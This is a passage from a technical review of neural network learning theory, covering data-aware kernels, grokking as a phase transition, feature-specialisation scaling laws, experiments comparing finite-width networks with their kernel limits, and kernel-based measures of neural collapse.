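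5. Kernel regression with Q gives the average predictions on the training set, f̄ = Q(Q + τ²I)⁻¹y. These give the errors r_j, which go back into the equation for C.

The correction to C is easiest to interpret for a linear activation, where the term with the errors increases the variance of the hidden weights along Σ r_j x_j, the direction in which the inputs correlate with the remaining errors. This resembles the rank-one change from the first gradient step in Ba and colleagues' analysis. Since C can stretch some input directions more than others, the data-aware kernel is also not limited by the rotational symmetry of the NNGP kernel and the NTK.

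As m grows with n, s_a, s_w and τ fixed, the correction vanishes. C returns to (s_w²/d) I, K_jk returns to s_w² x_j·x_k/d, and Q returns to s_a² times the NNGP kernel.

### One pass through the equations

Suppose a network has m = 100 units and a single training input x of length 1 with target 1. The hidden weights have prior variance 1, so s_w² = d. We set s_a² = 1/m = 0.01, which is the mean-field scaling, and τ² = 0.001.

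The calculation starts from the NNGP values. With C = I, K is 1 and Q is 0.465 × 0.01 = 0.00465. The prediction on the training input is 0.00465/0.00565 = 0.823, which leaves an error of 0.177 and r = 177. The derivative of Q with respect to K is 0.0019. The entry of C⁻¹ along x therefore becomes

1 − (177² − 177) × 0.0019/100 = 0.41,

and the variance of the hidden weights along x rises from 1 to 2.45. In every other direction it stays at 1.

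In the second pass, the new variance raises Q to 0.0062 and improves the prediction to 0.862, and the smaller error gives a variance of only 1.14. Further passes give variances of 1.89 and 1.24, and the variance converges to 1.45, where the prediction is 0.842. The Gaussian approximation needs large n and d, so it is not justified for a single example, and these numbers only illustrate how the calculation works.

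Changing s_a² to 1 and τ² to 0.1 leaves the infinite-width prediction at 0.823, but r is now only 1.77 and the variance along x rises by just 0.3%. Both networks have 100 units but differ in output scale, which again determines whether the features move.

Repeating the passes is an unreliable way to solve the equations. With a target of 1.5 instead of 1, the first pass in the mean-field case gives a negative variance. Seroussi and colleagues instead use the Newton–Krylov method, which solves nonlinear equations without explicit derivatives. They start at a very large width, where the NNGP values are almost correct, and lower the width in stages, using each solution as the starting point for the next. Kothapalli and Tirer go from 100,000 units to 500 in 24 hand-chosen stages.

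### Two small quantities instead of one

Seroussi and colleagues measure the size of the correction with a single number,

χ = (1/m) Σ r_j r_k Q_jk.

In the example, χ is 1.46 with the mean-field scaling and 0.015 with the other. For typical datasets, χ grows as n² times the mean squared training error, divided by m, so it can be of order one even when the network is so wide that 1/m is negligible. χ determines how much the features change, while treating units as independent introduces errors of order 1/m. An expansion in powers of 1/m treats χ and these errors as equally small, so it fails at large n.

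One example is a two-layer convolutional network in which each hidden unit applies the same weights to 20 separate patches of the input. With 1,600 training examples, the first-order expansion is valid only with far more than 633 hidden units. The full equations gave accurate predictions at 320 and 640 units, even where the network's root-mean-square test error was about half that of the infinite-width network.

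Seroussi and colleagues tested the equations on fully connected networks with two hidden layers, using 1,024 examples in 128 dimensions with labels from a small random network. They scaled down the output weights, as in the mean-field scaling. The variance of the first-layer weights along the label-generating direction was two to three times its infinite-width value, while the variance along other directions matched its infinite-width value. With the standard scaling, they found appreciable feature learning only at widths of order one, where the theory no longer applies.

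### Grokking as a phase transition

A zero-mean Gaussian cannot describe a layer in which some units have learned a feature and others have not. In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) take the log-probability of a single unit from step 2, drop the smaller second sum, and look for all the peaks of what remains.

Their main example is an erf network that learns the target y = H_1(z) + εH_3(z), a mix of the linear and cubic Hermite polynomials, with z = β·x as before and ε = −0.3. They replace sums over examples by averages over Gaussian inputs. The remaining error then has a linear part with coefficient b and a cubic part with coefficient c. The probability of a unit depends on its alignment p = w·β as e^(−dS(p)), with

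S(p) = p²/(2s_w²) − (2u/π)(p²/D)(b − 2cp²/D)², where D = 1 + 2s_w² + 2p² and u = n²s_a²/(τ⁴md).

The first term of S comes from the prior. With s_w² = 0.5 and d = 150, a typical unit has an alignment p of about 0.06, and p = 1 is about e^(−150) times as probable. The second term comes from the data and can offset this low prior probability. Since b is positive and c is negative, the two parts of the last bracket add rather than cancel. A unit aligned with β reduces the linear error and, because erf flattens out for large inputs, the cubic error as well.

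When u is small, S is lowest at p = 0. The variance of p grows gradually as u rises, and the data-aware kernel describes this phase well. When u reaches a critical value of about 30.2, two new minima near p = ±1 become as low as the one at zero, and a fraction of the units jumps to them. If all units jumped at once, the error would shrink and so would the gain from jumping. Units near 0 and units near ±1 therefore coexist over a range of u.

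Physicists call this kind of change a first-order transition. The condensation of water vapour is the standard example, since droplets and vapour coexist until all the vapour has condensed.

Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks with 700 units on 3,000 examples in 150 dimensions, with s_a² = 8/m. The critical value of u then corresponds to τ² = 0.18, and the networks began to learn the cubic part at about that noise level. The change became sharper as they scaled up the width, dimension and sample size together. The NNGP kernel would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part, one for each coefficient. The network needs far fewer because the linear part of the target already reveals the direction. They did not prove that this changes how the required number of samples grows with d.

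u depends on the output scale as well as the width. At fixed s_a and τ, a wider network has a smaller u and is less likely to reach the transition. If s_a² and τ² both shrink as 1/m, as in the mean-field scaling, u stays the same as the width grows.

The theory is an incomplete explanation of grokking. In Montanari and Wang's runs, grokking is a delay during training. Rubin and colleagues instead describe networks that have finished training, and the transition they find occurs as the noise, sample size or width changes. Averaging over inputs also removes the gap between training and test error from the theory, though Rubin and colleagues report that it appears in simulations with finite datasets.

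Their second example, addition modulo a prime number, has the same limitation because the training set contains every possible pair of numbers. They calculate all three phases, adding an unusual sixth-power penalty on the weights to make this tractable. With 1,000 units and the prime 401, the mixed phase begins when τ² falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, and the error shrinks by 30% in between.

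### The specialisation transition

Rubin and colleagues' target depends on a single direction. If the target instead has as many directions as a wide network has units, the trained network has to match its own units to those directions. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with the width m proportional to the input dimension d and the number of samples n proportional to d², so the number of samples is comparable to the number of weights.

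A "teacher" network with random weights generates the labels, and a "student" network of the same shape learns from them. The student samples from the posterior with the correct prior and noise level. Its average prediction therefore has the lowest mean squared error that any training method can achieve on average, and the theory gives this limit.

As with kernels, we can count coefficients to see what the student can learn. The quadratic part of the teacher's function has about d²/2 coefficients and the cubic part about d³/6. With n of order d², there are enough samples to determine the linear part and learn much about the quadratic part, but far too few to estimate the cubic part. However, all these coefficients come from the same md weights, and there are only about d² of them. A student that recovers the weights therefore also learns every higher part of the function.

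Barbier and colleagues find two phases as n/d² grows. In the first, the student learns the best quadratic approximation of the teacher without identifying any of its units. They call this phase universal because the error does not depend on the detailed distribution of the teacher's weights. The error is still below that of kernel regression.

Above a critical n/d², called the specialisation transition, individual student units start to align with individual teacher units. The transition is defined as the largest n/d² at which the average overlap between matched units is still zero. Units with larger output weights specialise first. If the output weights all have the same size, the units specialise together.

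The network's output is scaled by 1/√m, but its features need not be lazy because n is proportional to the number of weights, as in Montanari and Urbani's networks. In those networks, gradient descent moved the hidden weights at right angles to the target's direction, whereas samples from the posterior align with the teacher's units. Simulations with 75 units and 150 input dimensions agreed with the predicted error. A model with 33,750 fixed random features, about three times as many as the network has weights, did worse.

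### Features learned one at a time

Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, work out the order in which the features appear. Their teacher is

y = Σ v_i σ(w_i·x) + noise of variance Δ,

with perpendicular directions w_i of length 1 and strengths v_1 ≥ v_2 ≥ … whose squares add up to 1. The width m is again proportional to d, while n can be any number much larger than d. The activation must have no quadratic Hermite part, a condition that all odd functions satisfy.

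Their argument isolates one feature at a time. From the point of view of feature i, everything the student does not yet know about the other features acts as extra noise. The variance of this noise is the student's own error ε. Feature i therefore has the signal-to-noise ratio

snr_i = (n/d) v_i²/(Δ + ε).

The overlap q_i is the inner product of w_i and the corresponding direction in a sample from the posterior. It is the value of q between 0 and 1 that maximises

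snr_i g(q) + q + ln(1 − q),

where g(q) is the average product of two activations whose inputs have correlation q, after removing the linear part of σ. The error then follows from the overlaps as ε = Σ v_i² (g(1) − g(q_i)), so the equations again form a loop.

For the cubic activation H_3/√6, g(q) is q³. When q is small, q + ln(1 − q) is about −q²/2, which outweighs any multiple of q³, so q = 0 is always a local maximum. A second maximum, away from zero, becomes the higher one when snr_i reaches 1.456, so q_i jumps from 0 to 0.645. The change in Rubin and colleagues' model is sudden for the same reason.

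For example, suppose m = d = 1,000, Δ = 1, and the strengths fall as v_i ∝ 1/i, so that v_1² = 0.608. Before the student has learned anything, ε is 1. The strongest feature becomes learnable when (n/d) × 0.608/2 exceeds 1.456, or at about 4,800 samples. This figure is rough because the theory assumes that n is much larger than d.

At n = 1.6 million the solution has ε = 0.040. Feature 25 has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.50, just above the threshold, and feature 26 has 1.38, just below it, so the student has learned k_c = 25 features. Each learned feature contributes about (Δ + ε)d/n = 0.00065 to the error, for a total of 0.016. The 975 unlearned features contribute 0.023.

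| Samples n | Features learned k_c | Error ε | k_c·d/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 12 | 0.081 | 0.030 |
| 1.6 million | 25 | 0.040 | 0.016 |
| 6.4 million | 51 | 0.019 | 0.008 |

Quadrupling the number of samples doubles the number of learned features and halves the error, which stays at about 2.5 times k_c·d/n. Nguyen and Barbier derive that the error is proportional to k_c·d/n for any strengths v_i ∝ i^(−β) with β above 1/2. While the student is still learning features, k_c grows as (n/d)^(1/(2β)) and the error falls as n^(1/(2β) − 1). Once it has learned all m features, k_c stops growing and the error falls as 1/n. In the example, this happens at about 2.4 billion samples. A fixed kernel would make no progress on this target until n was around d³, or a billion.

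k_c can also guide the choice of width for a trained network. Nguyen and Barbier used Adam to train students of various widths on a teacher with 100 units in 200 dimensions. Beyond a certain width, the test error rose again because the extra units fitted noise. Students with a width near k_c followed the predicted power laws in n.

### What gradient descent may not reach

The posterior shows what can be learned from the data, but a training algorithm may not learn it in a reasonable time. Barbier and colleagues argue that for many teachers, the time needed for specialisation grows exponentially with d. They tested two Monte Carlo samplers, Adam, and an algorithm based on message passing. When the teacher's output weights took only a few distinct values, the algorithms failed to specialise and got stuck at the worse solutions that the theory also predicts. To reach the lowest error, they started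 the sampler close to the teacher's weights, which are unknown in a real problem.

Nguyen and Barbier's simulations have the same weakness. Their sampler starts with the first k_c directions equal to the teacher's, so it confirms the overlaps and the error but does not test the predicted value of k_c. Adam, which does not start from the teacher's directions, missed about 5% of the weakest features even at large n. Nguyen and Barbier cannot tell whether this is due to a fundamental limit on efficient algorithms or to their training settings.

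For the cubic activation in the example, a fundamental limit is plausible because finding one feature is equivalent to recovering a hidden direction from a noisy three-dimensional array. Known efficient algorithms for this problem need a much stronger signal than the theoretical minimum. Nguyen and Barbier conjecture that Adam learns features in the same order but with a higher threshold. If the threshold is higher only by a constant factor, the power laws keep their exponents.

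The formulas also lack proofs. Seroussi and colleagues have not shown that the equations for the data-aware kernel have a solution, or that the solution is unique. A solver that lowers the width in stages follows a single solution and could miss a better one far away, such as the aligned state in Rubin and colleagues' model. Barbier and colleagues rely on the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and on the hypothesis that the outputs of posterior samples on a new input are jointly Gaussian. Simulations with 300 input dimensions closely matched this hypothesis.

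Nguyen and Barbier assume that the overlaps settle at definite values and that the noise from the other features is Gaussian. Their equations can have several solutions, although they found only one in each experiment.

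## Experiments that vary width, output scale and learning rate

Experimenters can train hundreds of finite networks on a dataset and compare them with the exact infinite-width predictor for the same data. The result depends on how they measure the difference and on what else changes with the width.

### Measuring the departure from a kernel

The most direct measure is the relative change of the NTK during training,

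‖Θ_end − Θ_0‖ / ‖Θ_0‖,

where Θ_0 and Θ_end are the kernel matrices on a set of test inputs before and after training, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In lazy training it is close to zero. A large value does not mean that the change helps, however. If training doubles every entry, the relative change is 100%, but kernel regression makes the same predictions as before.

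The kernel's alignment with the target takes the task into account. It is

A = yᵀΘy / (|y|² Tr Θ),

where y is the list of test targets and Tr Θ is the sum of the diagonal entries. A is the share of the kernel's total strength that lies in the direction of the targets.

Suppose 100 test inputs have targets of 1 and −1 in equal numbers, and the starting kernel matrix is the identity. The alignment is then 0.01. If training adds 0.01 yyᵀ to the kernel, the strength along the targets doubles and the alignment rises to about 0.02, but the relative change in the kernel is only 10%. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that equals 1 for two kernels that differ only in scale, is 0.995, which indicates almost no change.

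In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues found the same problem in real networks. The unnormalised change in the kernel mostly reflected how far the weights had moved. CKA and a normalised version of the change stayed almost constant across all the output scales and sample sizes tested, because the target occupied only a few of the kernel's many directions. The alignment was clearly higher at smaller output scales and larger sample sizes.

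The third measure is the gap in test error between the network and the infinite-width predictor, usually NTK regression on the same training set. Both random initialization and feature learning contribute to this gap. Experimenters separate their effects with an ensemble, averaging the predictions of many networks trained on the same data from different random initializations. The error that averaging removes comes from the random initialization.

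### Finite width starts to hurt at about √m samples

Atanasov and colleagues trained ReLU networks to fit a polynomial of a single direction, y = Q_k(β·x), with degree k from 1 to 4 and inputs distributed uniformly over a sphere in 10 dimensions. Most of their networks had two hidden layers of equal width. They varied the width from 30 to about 2,150, the number of samples from 30 to 10,000 and the output scale α from 0.1 to 20. At each of the 1,800 settings, they trained 400 networks, one for each pairing of 20 training sets with 20 random initializations. They used learning rates small enough to approximate infinitely small steps and subtracted each network's initial output.

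Lazy networks (large α) always did worse than infinite-width NTK regression, though ensembles of 20 came close. Networks with small α beat infinite-width NTK regression at intermediate sample sizes but did worse than it with enough samples.

Atanasov and colleagues located the onset by finding the sample size at which ensembling halves the test error. This sample size grew roughly as √m, which is easiest to explain for lazy networks.

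1. The starting NTK differs from the infinite-width NTK by a random error of about 1/√m, with mean zero.
2. Kernel regression depends smoothly on the kernel, so each network's predictions are also off by about 1/√m. That adds about 1/m to the squared test error.
3. In an ensemble the random errors cancel to leading order. Its predictions are off by only about 1/m, which adds much less to the test error.
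4. On these polynomial targets the error of infinite-width NTK regression falls as 1/n². The 1/m from the random start does not fall with more data, so the two are equal when n is about √m.

Ignoring constants, finite width starts to matter at about 32 samples for 1,000 units and 100 samples for 10,000 units. A network can therefore have far more units than samples and fit every sample, while most of its test error comes from its random initialization.

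The square-root relation between width and the onset of finite-width effects depends on the task. If the infinite-width error falls as n^(−b) with the number of samples n, the onset is at about m^(1/b) samples for a network of width m. Atanasov and colleagues expect b to be below 2 on realistic tasks. With b = 1, a network of 10,000 units would reach the onset at about 10,000 samples instead of 100, and with b = 1/2 at about 100 million. Finite-width effects appear with fewer samples on easy tasks because the infinite-width network's error soon becomes very small.

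With feature learning, the error stops falling later and at a lower level. Atanasov and colleagues explain this with the NTK at the end of training. Regression with each network's final NTK gave nearly the same test error as the network, at every output scale and at widths of 177, 421 and 1,000. Where the error stops falling therefore depends on the variance of the final kernel, which is smaller at small α. When the starting weights are small, the kernel first grows a component along the training targets and then changes mainly in scale, so little of the starting randomness survives. Bordelon and Pehlevan's expansion predicts the same reduction in noise.

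A regression model with noisy random features reproduced the √m onset when the noise variance was proportional to 1/m. Strengthening the feature that matches the target lowered the model's error before and after the onset, as feature learning does in the networks. The model did not reproduce the way this benefit grows with n until the strengthening was allowed to grow as √n, and the paper describes the model as incomplete.

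For ensembles of width-100 networks on a linear target, averaging the final kernels and then doing a single regression gave the lowest error, and averaging the features did about as well. Both did better than averaging the outputs, by a large margin for lazy networks and a negligible one at small α. A likely reason is that regression inverts the kernel matrix, so averaging after the inversion leaves a systematic error that averaging before it mostly avoids.

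Raising the input dimension d from 5 to 50 made it easier for feature-learning networks to beat the infinite-width NTK, because the target depends on only one direction while the kernel has to cover all of them. Resampling the training set changed the results much less than resampling the initial weights. In Wide ResNets trained on 512 to 32,768 CIFAR-10 images to distinguish animals from vehicles, lazy networks did worse than feature-learning ones at every sample size and gained more from ensembling.

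The design has one weakness at small output scales, where changing the width also changes the training regime. At α = 0.1, widening the network from 30 to 2,150 units raises α√m from 0.5 to 4.6 and moves it from feature learning to mostly lazy training. At α = 20 every network is lazy, so widening it only reduces the random error.

### Widening a network without making it lazier

An experimenter can avoid this by holding α√m fixed. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST clothing images, split into two classes. They varied α over 11 orders of magnitude at several widths. The relative change of the NTK followed one curve for all widths when plotted against α√m, and so did the test error after they shifted and rescaled each curve. At the crossover, the change in the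 kernel was about as large as the initial kernel.

Below the crossover, the relative change in the kernel scaled as (α√m)^(−1.3). The paper's heuristic argument predicts an exponent of −2L/(L + 1) for L hidden layers, which is −1.5 for the three hidden layers used here. For a two-layer network it predicts −1. This agrees with the exactly solved linear network, where the kernel grows by a factor of about y/(α√m) when α√m is small.

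On the lazy side the change fell as 1/(α√m), or as 1/√m at fixed α. This is slower than the 1/m rate derived by Huang and Yau and by Dyer and Gur-Ari. The difference may come from the number of samples n, because the 1/m rate assumes that the width is much larger than n. Geiger and colleagues had to cut their dataset to 1,000 images to see the expected scaling of a different quantity, the output variance.

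At a fixed α√m, the test error of an ensemble hardly depended on width, although single networks improved as they widened. In these experiments, extra units helped only by reducing the random error, in both the lazy and feature-learning regimes. The same group had earlier held α fixed and found that the ensemble's error was lowest at an intermediate width. The new result explains this, because at fixed α the wider networks had left the feature-learning regime.

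Neither regime was always better. The fully connected networks usually did better in the lazy regime on MNIST digits, EMNIST letters, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. When Geiger and colleagues reduced the MNIST images to their ten main directions of variation, feature learning did slightly better. A convolutional network did better with feature learning on CIFAR-10, while on Fashion-MNIST its best α lay in a narrow range between the two regimes. Chizat and colleagues had suggested that feature learning should generally perform better, based partly on experiments on artificial data with a few relevant directions.

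The learning rate can confound a width sweep too. Many practical networks have no output factor, and their output weights start with variance 1/m. The initial output is then the same size as at γ = 1/2, but the NTK is about m times as large. For a linear network with one input of length 1 and hidden weights of variance 1, the kernel λ is about m + 1. At a fixed learning rate of η = 0.001, ηλ is about 0.1 for 100 units, 1 for 1,000, 2.5 for 2,500 and 5 for 5,000. By the thresholds of Lewkowycz and colleagues, the first two networks train lazily, the third goes through a catapult and the last diverges. In such a sweep, an effect of step size would look like a sharp effect of width.

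In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) started from a base case that matches kernel theory, with a small constant learning rate, squared error and no weight decay. They then added common training practices to it on CIFAR-10. Their fully connected networks had three layers of 2,048 units, and their convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels.

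In the base case, the infinite-width kernels outperformed the finite fully connected networks and the convolutional networks that end by flattening the image. Convolutional networks that average over all positions at the end outperformed their kernels. Ensembling brought the fully connected networks level with the kernels, so most of their deficit came from random initialization. Ensembles of the averaging networks performed well above the best kernels, so some of their advantage must come from something other than random initialization.

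Larger learning rates raised the accuracy of the fully connected networks by about 1–2 percentage points. Weight decay added another 1–2 points for every architecture. Both changes break the match with kernel regression even in wide networks. The usual ridge penalty in NTK regression cannot replace weight decay, because it corresponds to pulling the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero.

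Accuracy mostly rose with width. The exception was the flattening networks with the NTK scaling, which did best at an intermediate width, although all the widths had more than enough parameters to fit the data. This fits the results of Geiger and colleagues. Lee and colleagues conjecture that flattening networks can use their built-in treatment of shifted images only far from the kernel regime. At infinite width, this property provably has no effect on the output. If the conjecture is right, widening the network removes an advantage while reducing the noise.

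Comparing networks with their feature-learning limit instead of the NTK removes the effect of changes in laziness. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) reports that wide networks trained on fresh data have the same loss curves early in training and agree on individual test inputs. On CIFAR-5m, a dataset of several million CIFAR-like images, the agreement lasted throughout training at realistic widths. Internal representations and the effects of large learning rates were also consistent across widths.

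On ImageNet and language modelling, networks of different widths became less alike later in training. Part of the difference was the variance that falls as 1/m and that ensembling removes. But ensembles of narrow networks still did worse than a single wide one, so narrow networks also have a systematic disadvantage. Geiger and colleagues, who trained on a much easier task and a small fixed dataset, did not see this disadvantage in their ensembles.

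### A width beyond which features stop changing

In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) tried to find the width at which feature learning fades. They trained three-layer and four-layer ReLU networks of many widths on 100 images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, with 20 random starts per setting. They computed the NTK on 128 test images and tracked two summaries of it.

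The trace ratio is the growth of the NTK's trace from the start of training to the point of lowest test loss, divided by the starting trace. It should vanish in a lazy network. The effective rank measures how many eigenvalues matter. It equals 10 if ten eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, and 1 if a single eigenvalue dominates.

The effective rank grew as a power of m in narrow networks and levelled off in wider ones. The trace ratio began to fall at about the same width, around 500 units for the two MNIST-style datasets and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. It fell roughly as m^(−0.8) in the three-layer networks and m^(−0.7) in the four-layer ones, both again slower than 1/m. In the three-layer networks on CIFAR-10, however, the rank levelled off well before the trace ratio began to fall.

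Nikolaou and colleagues call this point the maximum width that supports feature learning, and note that feed-forward layers in large language models are more than ten times wider. The comparison is weak for two reasons. The networks were trained on 100 images, and theories by Seroussi and colleagues, among others, predict that feature learning at a given width grows with the number of samples. Nikolaou and colleagues also used the LeCun scheme, which is lazy at infinite width, whereas with mean-field scaling there would be no maximum. The effective rank is also a doubtful sign of feature learning, because they compare only the final rank, and the starting kernel changes with width too.

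Their other sweep varied the amount of data in small networks with 8 units per layer. The test loss fell with roughly the same exponent, about 0.5, whether they added units to a network with little data or data to a small network. The kernels changed differently, though, so similar loss curves can have different causes. Extra width raised the starting trace and the effective rank, while extra data did not change the starting trace, made the trace grow faster during training and lowered the rank.

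### Step size and optimiser when m, n and d are comparable

The sweeps over α and m all used small steps or tuned the learning rate for other reasons. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2023) kept the network fixed and changed how they trained it. Their two-layer tanh network had m = 1,500 units and d = 1,000 inputs, used the γ = 1/2 scaling, and was trained on n = 2,000 samples. The target was a smooth version of ReLU applied to a Gaussian input's component along one direction β, plus a small term in the input's length and some noise. They examined the eigenvalues of the weight matrix (multiplied by its transpose), the hidden-feature kernel and the NTK.

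| Training method | Learning rate | Test error | Eigenvalues after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch gradient descent | 5 | 0.364 | Same as at the start |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.1 | 0.369 | Same as at the start |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 22 | 0.238 | One eigenvalue far above the rest |
| Adam | 0.092 | 0.211 | Heavy tail of large eigenvalues |
| Regression with the starting NTK | – | 0.319 | – |

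The run with Adam, which adjusts the step size of each weight separately, and the large-step run both beat regression with the network's own starting NTK. The two small-step runs did worse than that regression even though their eigenvalues had not visibly changed, so an unchanged spectrum does not guarantee that a network will match the lazy predictor's error.

The cleanest comparison in Wang and colleagues' study is between small and large steps, because they used the same data and network at learning rates between about 4 and 12. Below a threshold, the largest eigenvalue stayed at the edge of the others and its eigenvector was nearly unrelated to β. Above the threshold, the eigenvalue separated from the others and its eigenvector aligned more and more strongly with β. Ba and colleagues' rank-one update would also produce a single outlier, but they analysed one step under mean-field scaling,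 whereas Wang and colleagues trained both layers to a loss below 10^(−5).

Wang and colleagues also prove why the distribution of the other eigenvalues does not change. When full-batch gradient descent trains only the hidden weights, and the network is wide enough relative to d, the training error goes to zero at learning rates up to order n. The weight matrix moves a distance of order √m, while its starting norm is of order m. A change that small can produce a few outliers but cannot shift the overall distribution of eigenvalues, so the spectrum can look almost random even when the network has learned the one direction that matters.

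The runs with Adam are harder to interpret because the optimiser and the step size change together. For a target with five relevant directions, the 100 strongest directions of the Adam-trained weights came closer to those five than the weights from either kind of gradient descent. But a heavy tail alone is not evidence of learning. Starting weights drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution gave a heavy-tailed kernel without training, and one network with a heavy tail after training predicted worse than a constant would.

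In a small convolutional network trained on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, full-batch gradient descent left the NTK's eigenvalues unchanged and reached 79% accuracy. Stochastic gradient descent reached 84% and Adam 86.4%, and both produced heavier tails in the eigenvalue distribution. The three methods ranked in the same order on the artificial data.

### Grokking as a late switch out of the lazy regime

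A single network can also pass from one regime to the other during training. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose this as an explanation of grokking in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. In their account, the network first fits the training data as kernel regression on its initial features would, with low training error but high test error. Its features then keep changing slowly until it reaches a solution that also works on new inputs.

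They give three conditions for the delay.

1. The strongest directions of the starting NTK are poorly aligned with the labels, so the kernel solution generalises badly.
2. The dataset is large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but not so large that the test error follows the training error from the start.
3. The network starts in the lazy regime.

The cubic target H_3 meets the first condition, since rotationally symmetric kernels put most of their strength into lower degrees.

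The third condition is the easiest to test, since the output scale controls it. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simple linear models first, cites experiments by Kumar and colleagues and lists four ways to remove the delay: scaling up the targets, or scaling down the inputs, the starting weights or the output. In the small linear network, all four raise the laziness ratio κ of Chizat and colleagues without changing the width. Doubling the target doubles κ, and so does halving the input or the output factor. Halving all the starting weights quadruples it.

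Kumar and colleagues report evidence for the same switch on MNIST, in one-layer transformers and in networks that learn from a teacher network. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses the two phases mathematically. The weights quickly get close to the lazy solution, then move much more slowly towards a small norm while still fitting the training data. In experiments it reviews, the switch came later and was less sharp without weight decay.

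The role of the weight norm is less certain than this account suggests. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that the norm and grokking often change together, but that it is unclear whether one causes the other.

A delay can also occur without a lazy start. Montanari and Wang's single units grok even though their weights move substantially from the beginning. A long delay between training and test error therefore does not show which regime the network started in. Changing the output scale is a better test. If the delay disappears when κ rises, a lazy start was probably the cause.

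### Strong feature learning with no benefit

In all these experiments, features can change a great deal without improving predictions. Göring, London and colleagues (2025) test this directly in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*. They separate the strength of feature learning, meaning how much the representation changes, from its quality, which they measure as the test error of NTK regression minus the network's test error.

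By the second measure, feature learning can help a lot. Networks beat their NTK by orders of magnitude once they had more than about 1,000 samples, both on "staircase" functions, which are sums of products of more and more inputs, and on functions that depend on only a few input directions. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet and its NTK improved at similar rates up to about 10,000 images.

One minus the centered kernel alignment (CKA) between the neural tangent kernel (NTK) before and after training served as the measure of feature-learning strength. The same networks were trained on the true labels and on shuffled labels, which can only be memorized. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the strength was about the same in both cases. For a fully connected network on staircase functions, it rose at about 3,000 samples only with the true labels. Rescaling the network's output removed this difference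 but barely changed the test error, which suggests that the rise was not a reliable sign of useful features.

A second measure is the number of directions of the last hidden layer's kernel needed to account for 95% of the trained network's output. This measure also failed to distinguish true labels from shuffled ones, on both kinds of data. Göring and colleagues point to earlier work in which neural collapse, an extreme case of using few directions, occurs without good generalisation.

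Part of the result may come from the choice of CKA, which Atanasov and colleagues had already found too coarse to detect learning in a few directions. Their alignment measure did track the benefit of feature learning on polynomial targets, but it uses the targets of the test inputs, which a measure of strength does not. It therefore can't be computed for a new task when those targets are unknown.

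## Neural collapse in two-layer networks as input dimension grows

When a classifier keeps training after it has fitted every training label, the features in its last hidden layer tend to gather tightly around one point per class. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this in 2020 and named it neural collapse. Features vary less and less within each class (NC1), the class means move towards a symmetric arrangement (NC2), and the output weights line up with the class means (NC3). In the symmetric arrangement, the class means have equal lengths and equal angles between them once the overall mean is subtracted. When there are only two classes, their means then point in opposite directions.

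Most theories of neural collapse treat the features as free variables that training can place anywhere. Kothapalli and Tirer point out that such theories give the same answer for any input data, so they cannot predict whether features collapse more on one dataset than on another. Kothapalli and Tirer instead use kernels, which tie the features to the inputs. Hong and Ling (2026), in *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, also drop the free-features assumption and study collapse in shallow networks on general data. The NNGP kernel, the NTK and the data-aware kernel each predict how collapsed a two-layer network's features should be, so a trained network can be checked against all three.

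### Computing NC1 from a kernel

NC1 also refers to the ratio of the features' within-class variance to their between-class variance, with each variance summed over all features. Lower values mean more collapse. A kernel gives the inner products of feature vectors, which are enough to compute this ratio. For two classes of equal size, the calculation uses three averages of the kernel over the training inputs: D over each input paired with itself, S over all pairs from the same class, and B over all pairs from different classes.

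1. The inner product of two averages is the average of the inner products, so S is the squared length of a class mean (averaged over the two classes).
2. Variance is the mean squared length minus the squared length of the mean. The within-class variance is therefore D − S.
3. Each class mean lies half the gap from the overall mean, and the squared gap is 2S − 2B. The between-class variance is a quarter of that, (S − B)/2.

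The result is

NC1 = 2(D − S)/(S − B).

With D = 1, S = 0.8 and B = 0.2, NC1 is 0.67. If training raises S to 0.95 and lowers B to 0, NC1 falls to 0.11. NC1 does not depend on the overall scale of the features, because multiplying the whole kernel by a constant leaves it unchanged.

Kothapalli and Tirer give the formula for any number of classes C. If S_c is the average of the kernel over all pairs of inputs from class c, then the within-class variance is D minus the average of the S_c over classes. The between-class variance is the average of the S_c minus the average of the kernel over all pairs of inputs.

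### Why the NTK is no more collapsed than the NNGP kernel

Kothapalli and Tirer show that the NTK's features are not more collapsed than those of the untrained network's NNGP kernel, even though collapse happens during training.

Their simplest case has ReLU units, no biases and one-dimensional inputs, with one class on the negative side of zero and the other on the positive side. Each hidden unit is active for only one class, depending on the sign of its weight. If the weights have variance 1, the NNGP kernel is xx′/2 for two inputs from the same class and 0 for inputs from different classes. The NTK adds to this xx′ times the probability that a unit is active for both inputs, which is 1/2 within a class and 0 between classes. The NTK is therefore twice the NNGP kernel, and NC1 is the same for both.

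The value of NC1 in this case is less clear because the paper gives two formulas. For equal classes with means μ_1 and μ_2 and variances σ_1² and σ_2², the main text gives 2(σ_1² + σ_2²)/(μ_1 − μ_2)² and the appendix gives 2(σ_1² + σ_2²)/(μ_1² + μ_2²). With means of ±2 and variances of 0.25, these come to 0.0625 and 0.125. The measured value is about 0.11, which favours the appendix formula. The main text's formula is the NC1 of the raw inputs. It uses μ_1μ_2 for the average kernel between classes, which is correct for the inputs but not for ReLU features, where the average is 0. ReLU makes the opposite class means perpendicular, which halves the between-class variance.

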